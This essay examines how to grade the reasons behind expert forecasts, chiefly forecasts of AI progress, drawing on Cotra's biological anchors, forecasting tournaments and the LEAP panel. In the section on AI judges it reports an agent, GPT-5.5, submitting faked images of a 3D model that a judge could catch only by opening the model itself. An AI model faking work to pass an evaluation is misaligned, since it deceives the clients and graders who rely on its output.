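According to *Hindsight Bias* (2012), more than 800 scholarly papers have featured the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the original experiments and two failures. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment closest to what a grader has to do, in which people had to ignore the outcome, and found an effect of 0.6 standard deviations.

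Outcome bias, a related mistake, is rating a decision by its result even when the odds at the time are known. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988. In one of their cases, a doctor recommends an operation that kills 8% of patients. Readers knew everything the doctor knew, but they rated the doctor's thinking lower if the patient died. When asked, they agreed that the outcome should not count.

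A bad outcome should make some difference to a grader who knows little about an expert, but usually not much. Suppose that events to which good reasoners give 70% happen 70% of the time, and events to which poor reasoners give 70% happen half the time. A grader who thinks the engineer equally likely to be either should, after one miss, still give her a

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5) = 37.5%

chance of being a good reasoner. With her full rationale to read, the grader should rely on the miss even less.

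### "Right, but early"

Tetlock's 2005 book describes defences that experts use to explain an outcome, and each is sometimes true. The table applies them to the battery engineer in 2033, assuming sales have not matched the forecast.

| Defence | What she might argue | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | Governments never built the chargers she had assumed | She wrote down the condition in 2026 |
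| Outside shock | A war cut off a vital material | Production was on course until the war |
| Close call | One more factory would have been enough | The factory was nearly ready |
| Off on timing | The cars will sell by 2035 | Her premises came true, and she can name the cause of the delay |
| Unpredictable subject | Nobody can forecast car sales | She said so before the miss |
| The right mistake | Preparing too early was better than too late | She said in advance which error she was trying to avoid |
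| Bad luck | Events with a 30% chance do happen | About 70% of her other 70% forecasts came true |

Experts tend to use such arguments to excuse their failed forecasts but not to question their successful ones. Tetlock subtitled his 1998 paper on these defences "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right". An engineer who wants credit for a forecast that nearly came true should also accept losing credit for a correct forecast that nearly failed.

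"Right, but early" is the hardest defence to judge, because it may take decades to settle. The engineer's own record helps, because she wrote in 2026 that if scrap stayed high, she would expect even odds of reaching the sales mark by 2036. If scrap does stay high and the cars sell in 2035, she can fairly say that she understood what would cause a delay but underestimated how likely it was. If both premises come true and sales still miss for no clear reason, her argument left out something that "early" doesn't explain.

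Until the cars sell, the claim that she was early is a new forecast. It should carry a new date and probability, or she can repeat it indefinitely. The Japanese experts who always expected a way to stop cancer spreading to be 15 to 21 years away could have claimed to be early after every survey. Even if she proves to have been early, her date was wrong, and a carmaker that built a factory too soon still lost money. A grader should record a miss for the date and give credit only for the premises.

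### How well the remedies work

Recording the premises in advance protects against faulty memory. Fischhoff recounts a study in which people gave probabilities for events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. When asked up to six months later what probabilities they had given, they remembered higher ones than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. A written record corrects this and stops a grader from deciding afterwards which premises mattered. It doesn't settle what vague wording means. The Japanese panels had the original wording in front of them and still judged most topics partly realised.

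Hiding the outcome is much safer than telling graders to ignore it, given how little that instruction helped Fischhoff's students. The simplest way to hide it is to rate the reasoning as soon as the expert submits it. For old forecasts, organisers can look for graders who don't know the result. To measure how much the outcome affects ratings, they could also copy Fischhoff and tell a random half of the graders that the technology arrived and the other half that it did not. But graders who don't know the outcome can still rate poorly, as the ACE raters did.

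Graders who check a premise will learn whether it came true, but they can do this without knowing whether the forecast came true. For example, someone who looks up scrap rates in January 2030 doesn't yet know the sales figures for 2032.

**Using several independent graders** reduces individual errors but not a bias they all share. Suppose that graders who know an outcome overestimate its probability by an average of 11 points, and that their estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points. One grader's typical error is √(20² + 11²) = 23 points. The average of twenty graders has a typical error of √(20²/20 + 11²) = 12 points, and adding more graders cannot bring it below 11. Each of Fischhoff's percentages for the Gurkha war was already an average of 20 students' estimates.

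The ACE organisers also corrected for strict and lenient raters. If someone's ratings averaged half a point higher than other people's ratings of the same rationales, the organisers subtracted half a point from that person's ratings. This makes scores fairer to experts who had different raters, but it doesn't correct for a preference for long rationales that raters share.

**Language models** can grade old rationales without hindsight if their training data predates the outcome, as GPT-4o's did when it scored the 2025 forecasts. A newer model's training data may include the outcome, and the model may be no better at ignoring it than Fischhoff's students were. Twenty runs of one model also aren't twenty independent graders, because every run may make the same mistake.

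Models also make it easier to write for the grader. An expert with access to the same model can revise her rationale until its score rises, without changing her forecast. Organisers could keep the model or its instructions secret, but experts would then learn less from their grades.

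## AI timing arguments that can already be graded

Researchers have argued about when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, and AI has recently advanced fast enough that some of their arguments can be tested.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of AI researchers and theorists when machines would carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median year given for a 50% chance was 2040. Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches might contribute most, allowing more than one choice. About 48% picked cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets.

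Companies build today's leading AI systems by training neural networks on very large datasets with very fast hardware. Neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware each got fewer votes than cognitive science, which has played a much smaller part. But the votes don't help much in judging the dates, because nobody had to say how much later the machines would arrive if a favoured approach failed.

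*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the arguments behind five well-known predictions, including the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop. The researchers who wrote it knew as much about the subject as anyone, but they were far too optimistic in thinking that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in a single summer.

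In a 1965 paper for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs following explicit rules would soon stall, because people cope with ambiguity without such rules. Armstrong and colleagues found him largely right about the programs of his day. But today's translation programs learned from examples, a method his argument did not cover. An argument about what one method cannot do supports a late date only if we also assume that nobody will find a better method soon.

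### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known model of AI timing in 2020. She asked when someone could afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median date was 2050. By 2026, when Scott Alexander published *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the debate was about dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

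The model multiplies three things: the money spent on a training run, the computation that each dollar buys, and the efficiency with which algorithms use it. The product is called effective computing. If it grows by a factor g each year and has to grow by a factor R in total, the wait is

ln R / ln g years.

Cotra's date therefore depends on four premises.

| Premise | What Cotra wrote | What happened |
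|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | A weighted average of several guesses, from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution | Nobody can tell yet |
| Spending | $1 billion on one training run by 2025, then doubling about every 2.5 years | Yearly growth close to the forecast |
| Hardware | The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years | Yearly fall close to the forecast, but from a lower starting price |
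| Algorithms | The computing needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years | It halved about every 7.6 months |

Alexander gave the verdicts on growth, drawing on a report card that John Crox wrote in 2025 for a later version of the model. Crox used figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. Cotra's inputs implied that effective computing would grow 3.6-fold a year, with algorithms becoming 1.3 times as efficient each year. Effective computing actually grew 10.7-fold a year, because computing itself grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient.

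A simplified version of the model shows how each mistake changed the date. Alexander describes the distance to be covered as about twelve powers of ten, so R is a trillion.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Cotra's, with true growth in computing | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Cotra's, with true algorithmic progress | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| True rates for both | 10.7 | 11.7 |

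Averaged over the two orders in which the errors can be corrected, algorithms account for 7.4 of the 9.9 years of error and computing for 2.5. Cotra's own date was later than the one this version gives, mainly because she expected spending to slow eventually. But Crox's correction of the full model leads to the same conclusion, giving 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers.

#### Where the algorithm premise went wrong

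Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much computing later programs needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined test but not at a vague goal.

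A halving every 16 months is growth of 1.7-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of her error on algorithms came from her evidence, which gave 1.7 instead of the true 3.0, and the remaining third came from her adjustment of 1.7 down to 1.3. Alexander explains that later research found much slower measured progress on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

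A careful reader could have spotted the weak premise in 2020, because Cotra wrote that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist quoted this and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for its core inputs instead of ranges. The model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

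However, Cotra's warnings only partly predicted which of her premises would fail. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra also called her hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", yet the yearly fall in prices was close to her forecast. A rater in 2020 could have marked down both premises for thin evidence, but could not have known that only one would fail badly, or that correcting it would make the forecast date earlier.

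#### What Cotra changed herself

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Some of her corrections concerned hardware. She had based her prices on a chip that was already being replaced by one that did two to three times as much computation per dollar. Large companies also paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used, and they were getting about half of a chip's theoretical speed instead of the third she had assumed. Together, these corrections raise the computation per dollar by a factor of 6 to 14, which shortens the forecast by one and a half to two years at her own growth rate.

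Most of the shift came from the first premise, because Cotra had decided that a less capable AI would be enough, roughly one that can automate AI research. She moved her date ten years in the right direction without fixing the premise that was most wrong. Anyone scoring only the date would think she had learned from her mistake.

Nobody can yet fully check the premise about how much computing is needed. Alexander argues that one part of Cotra's range can already be ruled out. That part assumed that an AI able to handle tasks lasting seconds would be enough, and AI systems can now do most such tasks without having transformed the world. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the requirement was always the hard part. The objection has some force, because at Cotra's growth rate an error of about 13,000-fold in the requirement would move the date as far as the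 algorithm error did, and her guesses at the requirement differed by much more than that. If the true requirement turns out to be very different from her average, the model will have done well so far partly by luck.

The inputs also may not have produced the date at all. A forecaster who put the true rate of algorithmic progress into the model in 2020 would have got a date in the early 2030s, which few people then took seriously. She might have decided that another input was wrong and changed it until the date looked reasonable. A premise check cannot detect this, because it assumes she would have accepted whatever date her premises implied.

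Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method and expected AI to arrive sooner. He thought a new approach would probably make the calculation obsolete, and Alexander sees no sign of one so far. But Yudkowsky argued that either deep learning would pay off early or people would find something else before the 2050s. He gets credit for that either-or claim, but not for his emphasis on a new approach.

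### Superforecasters try the same premises

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about several quantities similar to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar compared the superforecasters' median answers with Cotra's.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| That cost doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
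| The price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| The computing an algorithm needs halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

With the superforecasters' numbers, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 instead of 2050. Most of the difference comes from spending and prices. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* describes a similar effect on an Epoch AI model, whose median moves from 2036 to 2065.

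The questions did not match Cotra's exactly. The one on algorithms, for instance, covered only image classification. Still, the superforecasters were more accurate than Cotra on the premise that contributed most to the error in her date, but they lost this advantage because their spending forecasts were much too low.

In their written summaries, the tournament's teams gave several reasons for the low spending forecasts. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, to a shortage of text for training language models, and to a calculation that the old trend would soon exceed the budgets of even the largest companies. That calculation was correct for the old trend, in which computing doubled every three to four months, but the forecasters treated it as an argument against slower growth too. A newer analysis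 had already found a doubling time of about six months. At that rate, $10 million in October 2022 becomes $200 million by the end of 2024.

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run so far already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024. It was still less than a tenth of Cotra's $1 billion, so nobody could yet tell which forecast would end up closer.

The forecasts of hardware prices contained an error that a fact-checker could have caught in 2022 by looking up the price of a current chip. One team admitted in its summary that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many of them had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted future prices worse than those already achieved. The team noticed the error but submitted its forecast anyway.

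*Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* uses such an early check. It ignores the tournament's later spending forecasts because the near-term ones looked so wrong, and stays close to Cotra with a doubling time of three years.

Even perfect grades for these inputs would have settled little of the disagreement between Cotra and the superforecasters. Her model gives transformative AI about a 35% chance by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' inputs. The median superforecaster gave only 3.75% when asked directly, in a survey that defined transformative AI by a year of more than 15% world economic growth. The superforecasters evidently rejected the model itself, and checking prices and budgets would not test their reasons.

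Their answers were not fully consistent either. They gave such growth a lower chance by 2100 (3%) than by 2070, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts' answers had the same problem, with 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100.

### How the tournament's AI forecasts turned out

The first results came in 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported accuracy on 38 questions. For four measures of AI progress, it gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened. The measures include MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

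| What AI achieved | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The best system had reached 94.8% on MATH by January 2025, according to Barnett's (2021) question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025*. Some of the forecasts could have failed before then. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt pointed out in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that a forecast for 2024 is certainly too low if AI has already passed it.

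Multiplying the ratios between the two columns suggests the results favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. That would be right if the four results were independent, but all four may reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people thought. In that case the evidence is closer to 2 or 4 to 1. The experts were surprised too, since they gave these outcomes only a 25% chance on average.

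Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. In climate technology, unlike in AI, both groups expected too much progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters must therefore have had reasons specific to AI for their low numbers there, rather than a general habit of doubting new technology.

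#### The reasons for expecting little

Hadshar collected the teams' arguments about when advanced AI would arrive. These arguments concern later and larger developments than the benchmarks do, but they are the best available record of why people expected slow progress.

On the benchmarks, the trend of the previous few years was a better guide than the longer history of AI. A common argument from that history was that AI had been around for some 75 years and enthusiasts had repeatedly promised too much. This was true, and good forecasters tend to use this kind of comparison class. But it groups the recent period with decades of different methods and much smaller computers, and other forecasters in the same teams preferred to extend the recent trend.

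Another argument was that progress needed a fundamental breakthrough, not just larger models. One team called current research a dead end. Alexander finds that the old trends have mostly held since, with one visible bend around 2024, when companies began letting models reason at length before answering. Nobody wrote down what would count as a breakthrough, so a sceptic could say this change was one, an optimist could disagree, and the premise can't get a clear grade.

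Some reasons had little to do with AI's abilities. One question required a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Several forecasters gave late dates partly because researchers might never bother with that game, so the superforecasters' median of 2060 is not purely an estimate of when AI will be that capable.

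One team warned that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI". Like the remarks about superconductors in the Japanese survey, this warning stands out because it came true, and the summary number in the same document hardly reflected it. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### A panel that records its reasons

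The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, gives graders far more material. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same monthly surveys. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and that their rationales averaged 92 words, much longer than those in the ACE tournament. All participants together wrote 1.7 million words. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

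The organisers sort the arguments on each question by whether people with high or low forecasts made them. This shows what the two groups believe, but experts don't state a probability for each premise or say how their forecast would change if that premise proved false.

Question wording can also mislead. Some questions ask what panellists will say in a future survey, and a reader pointed out that the organisers had reported answers to one of these as forecasts of the outcome itself. The organisers corrected their report, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

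### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, 277 of the experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Their estimates for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of them giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

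Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, on 20 November 2026, about 14 months after the survey closed. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI (November 2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

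#### Does the proof settle the question?

AI contributed enough to count under any reading of the terms. Some panellists thought that any real speed-up of human research should count. Others were stricter, and one noted that the terms require a contribution "likely not producible without AI". Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

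Many forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, and that the only award so far took more than seven. They concluded that 2027 and 2030 were almost impossible whatever AI could do. That follows only if the question resolves when the prize is awarded rather than when the proof is published. The table shows the median expert's Brier scores, assuming that the prize is eventually awarded.

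| Forecast | If the proof counts | If the prize counts, after two or three years | If the prize counts, after seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 20% by 2030 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% by 2040 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

An expert who said 10% because of the prize rules may therefore earn an excellent score for 2027, even though AI solved the problem a year earlier. Another who said 10% because they thought AI could not do such mathematics would earn the same score despite a badly mistaken argument.

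#### Grading the reasons

The arguments that LEAP recorded can be set beside the way the proof came about.

| Reason given in 2025 | Camp | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind says it is close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes | High | Another company's AI solved another problem |
| Mathematics has clear structure, and its results can be verified | High | A computer checked the whole proof |
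| Better language models will be enough, with tools such as Lean and human partners | High | A mathematician, a language model and Lean produced the proof |
| AI cannot produce the new concepts that these problems need | Low | AI helped to solve one, though mathematicians may dispute how new its ideas are |
| The field needs entirely new architectures | Low | Claude belongs to the same family of systems as in 2025, as far as is publicly known |
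| People have solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years | Low | True, but a poor guide to the next two years |

Scoring only the two camps' probabilities would give everyone with a high forecast equal credit, whatever their reasons. Somebody who gave 50% by 2030 because of DeepMind's announcement was right about the outcome but wrong about how it would happen. A forecaster who gave the same probability because they expected language models, proof checkers and mathematicians to work well together described what happened very closely, and deserves more trust on the next question about AI in mathematics.

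The arguments for low forecasts failed in different ways. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Institute, which awards the prizes, said that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. One expert on the panel wrote that the current generation of AI could not do creative mathematics of this kind. That may have been accurate in September 2025, but a forecast for 2030 also needs a premise about how fast AI will change. Dreyfus's argument had the same gap, though the better method took decades to appear in his case and 14 months in this one.

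A single success is weak evidence that a low forecast was wrong, since events with a 20% chance do happen. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that language models cannot do the task at all. Experts who based a low forecast on that claim relied on a premise that has now been refuted, while those who thought success was possible but unlikely may only have been unlucky.

The historical argument deserves a closer look, because it is the kind that raters usually reward. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. Over the 2.3 years from the survey to the end of 2027, the chance of another solution is

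1 − e^(−0.04 × 2.3) = 9%,

and it rises to 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040. These figures are for a solution by anyone, with or without AI. Yet they almost match the median expert's 10% and 20%. Up to 2030, the median expert was in effect predicting no increase in the pace of solutions, provided that AI had a hand in every one. The recent Olympiad results were a reason to expect more than that, and many people with high forecasts cited them. Sceptics replied, correctly, that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted student an afternoon and a Millennium problem can take a career.

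#### A faster miss in programming

The panel's forecast on a smaller question had already proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

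The set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant five correct answers. A reader commented that earlier models had each solved one problem but had together solved three different ones, which makes the advance look smaller. AI still reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early. A grader would want to know whether the experts expected AI to stop improving or had not noticed that reaching 33% took only five correct answers.

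### AI 2027 and the revisions of 2026

AI forecasts can also be too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes AI progress month by month. In the scenario, an AI codes better than any human by March 2027. In February 2026, the authors' organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded the scenario's claims about 2025. It estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and judged most of the descriptive claims to be on schedule.

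A pace is more informative than a count of hits and misses because a reader can apply it to later dates. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 35 months, until March 2028. But the scenario also assumes that AI speeds up AI research, so its later stages should go faster than its early ones. The first year's pace is weak evidence for or against that assumption.

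The score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software faults, was one of the slower-growing measures. The scenario has agents scoring 85% by mid-2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, many other forecasters also aimed too high, expecting the best score to be near 90% at the end of the year, when it was about 80%.

The forecasters argued, with good reason, that the test suits models that reason at length, that companies tune their models for it, and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the range. According to Epoch AI's review, all of these arguments were broadly right, and it is puzzling that scores did not go higher. Each argument supports a rise from the 72% at which the best models started, but none determines how large the rise should be. Forecasters can be right about every premise and still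 predict the wrong score if the premises only show which way it will move.

The AI Futures Project has since changed the argument behind its dates. Its original model forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model relied on time horizons, which the research organisation METR uses to measure the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a person. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) adds evidence on how much AI speeds up developers' work and how much revenue it earns. The dates became only slightly earlier, but the forecasters say they are more confident in them.

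Anyone scoring only dates would record almost no change, but someone grading the reasons has two arguments to follow and should keep checking the old one. If time horizons turn out to have been a poor guide, the earlier date was partly luck, even if the new evidence supports that date.

LEAP's experts also raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average among experts who answered in both 2025 and spring 2026 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The June 2026 summary gives the size of these shifts but not the reasons for them. Some people may have reacted to better models and others to wider use, and those reasons would need to be checked differently.

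Two of the panel's other forecasts suggest that its members assumed, without saying so, that progress would slow. When the survey began in April 2026, the best AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median expert expected that in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028.

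These are medians, so possibly no expert gave both answers, but many must have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The start of the forecast already looked too cautious before the survey closed, because on 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If AI reaches eight hours in 2027, readers should be able to tell from the experts' rationales whether they had a reason to expect a slowdown or had just picked a round year.

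## A procedure for recording and grading reasons about AI

LEAP's experts already write down their reasons every month. To grade those reasons, the organisers would need a few more answers from each expert and some people to check those answers later. Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole, but there is evidence for most of its parts.

### What the experts write

Each expert first works alone, writing down her reasons, including the best one against her own view, before she gives a date or a probability. In an experiment by Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, people considered fewer sides of an issue after committing to a position. In a study by Koriat and colleagues, volunteers became clearly better calibrated only if they argued against their own answer.

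She then names up to three premises, a number small enough that she can think each one through. For each, she gives a measure, the source of the figure, a deadline, a probability, and the forecast she would make if the premise failed. She also picks the most likely cause of a wrong forecast from a fixed list. Graders later choose from the same list and compare the answers, a comparison that isn't possible with the categories in the Japanese surveys.

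A program or an assistant checks the arithmetic and the current figures as soon as the record arrives. Of all the steps, this one may bring the most benefit for the effort. Making the British analysts' probabilities add up to 100% cut their error by about a third, and a quick check of a chip's price would have kept a tournament team from relying on an outdated Wikipedia article.

The experts then read some of one another's records, with names removed, before seeing the median, and may change their answers. The evidence that exchanging reasons improves accuracy is weak, but circulating relevant facts helped in RAND's experiments, so an organiser who is short of time could circulate only the facts.

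### Who grades, and what the experts get back

Three people from outside the panel rate the reasoning within a few weeks, before anyone knows the outcome. A language model can add its own score with little extra work. Organisers should use these ratings to decide which rationales to distrust. They should not reward experts for high ratings, because ACE forecasters judged on process were less accurate than those judged on results.

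Two other people check each premise at its deadline and mark it as true, failed or impossible to tell. They can't mark it partly true, because one Japanese survey's realisation rate went from 10% to 68% depending only on how partial cases were counted. Software can do much of the looking up. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that searched the web to write 1,499 forecasting questions and settled them several months later.

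After each check, the expert receives the mark, the panel's median probability for that premise, and a reminder of the forecast she had said she would make after such a result. She earns points only for beating the median, so she gains nothing by choosing safe premises. When the forecast itself resolves, she also receives her score and, where the premises allow it, the error attribution. The organisers keep cancelled questions displayed with the resolved ones, as Bright Line Watch does, so that nobody can remove a failure unnoticed.

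### An invented record

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed, such as 3D models, building designs and data analyses. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours. Human graders compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

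Suppose a labour economist read this result at the end of that month. She gave a 20% chance that some agent would pass 40% by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. The table shows her three premises, the chance she would give for the 2027 forecast if each one failed, and the mark each received in December 2026.

| Premise | Measure | Probability | Forecast if it fails | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
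| Scores will rise slowly | Best score under 10% at the end of July 2026 | 80% | 60% | Failed: 16.1% |
| AI can't judge such work, so companies can't cheaply train agents to do it | AI judges overrate a new agent's score by at least half in the first public test of 2026 | 75% | 50% | True: they overrated two agents about 2.5-fold and 3-fold |
| Companies won't gather many such projects for training | No leading company trains on 10,000 of them by the end of 2026 | 60% | 35% | Impossible to tell |

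Her numbers are consistent if she would forecast 10% when a premise comes true. For the premise about slow progress, 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20, and the same calculation gives 0.20 for the other two.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a page of results from November 2026, gives that model a score of 41.3%. The economist's Brier score is therefore 0.64, and her median date was about three years too late, but she learns much more from the premises.

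#### Slow progress

This premise looked sound for months. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* quotes a score of less than 5% after six months. In July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The testers allowed it $150 of computing per project and other models $50, and US export controls stopped the test after 218 projects. If it had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, so the premise would still have failed.

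An April deadline would have misled her. The record then was 4.17%, up from 2.5% six months earlier, so it was doubling about every eight months. At that pace it would reach 40% in the summer of 2028. By July the score had doubled about every three months since launch, a pace that would take it to 40% in November 2026. That extrapolation was partly lucky, since a score can't keep doubling once it passes 50%. But organisers should check a premise about pace on at least two dates before telling an expert she was right.

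The economist deserves some credit for saying in 2025 that a score above 10% by July would raise her forecast to 60%. If the organisers had applied this rule automatically, her Brier score from then on would have been 0.16.

#### AI judges

The testers found that AI judges overrated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the 3D model itself. The economist was right that AI judges are weak, but wrong that this would hold agents back. Marking her premise "true" would hide that error, so her feedback should also show the 10% chance she gave of reaching 40% if the premise held.

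This result also suggests that people should grade any premise that takes judgment, but organisers should check closely how well those graders agree. Mazeika and colleagues report agreement above 94%, but graders agree easily when nearly every project fails. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on about 95% of them. Borderline cases matter at the new score of 41.3%, which is about 99 passes out of 240 projects, only three more than a score of 40%.

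#### Training data

Companies keep the details of their training data private, so outsiders can't grade the third premise. The economist should have chosen something outsiders could observe, such as whether companies advertise to buy freelancers' old projects. Secrecy also leaves some doubt about her premise on AI judges, because a company may have a better judge than the ones in the public test.

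### Which premises are worth checking

The Forecasting Research Institute measures how much the answer to one question should reduce a person's uncertainty about another. The uncertainty in a probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If a premise has probability c, and the forecast is p₁ if it comes true and p₀ if it fails, then checking it should remove a share of the uncertainty equal to

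1 − [c H(p₁) + (1 − c) H(p₀)] / H(p).

For the economist's premise about slow progress, this is 1 − 0.395/0.500 = 21%. It is 17% for the premise about AI judges and 9% for the one about training data. Organisers who have time to check only one premise should check the one about slow progress.

To find questions with high values, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, for about an hour each. The interviewees named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters said how each answer would change their view. Nine of the 13 questions in the final comparison scored higher than any of the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews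 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

That is good evidence for asking experts what would change their minds instead of using popular questions. But only eight people judged the questions, and they estimated how much they would change their minds, not how much they did. Even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond, would remove only 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the best popular question. The work was so laborious that the researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

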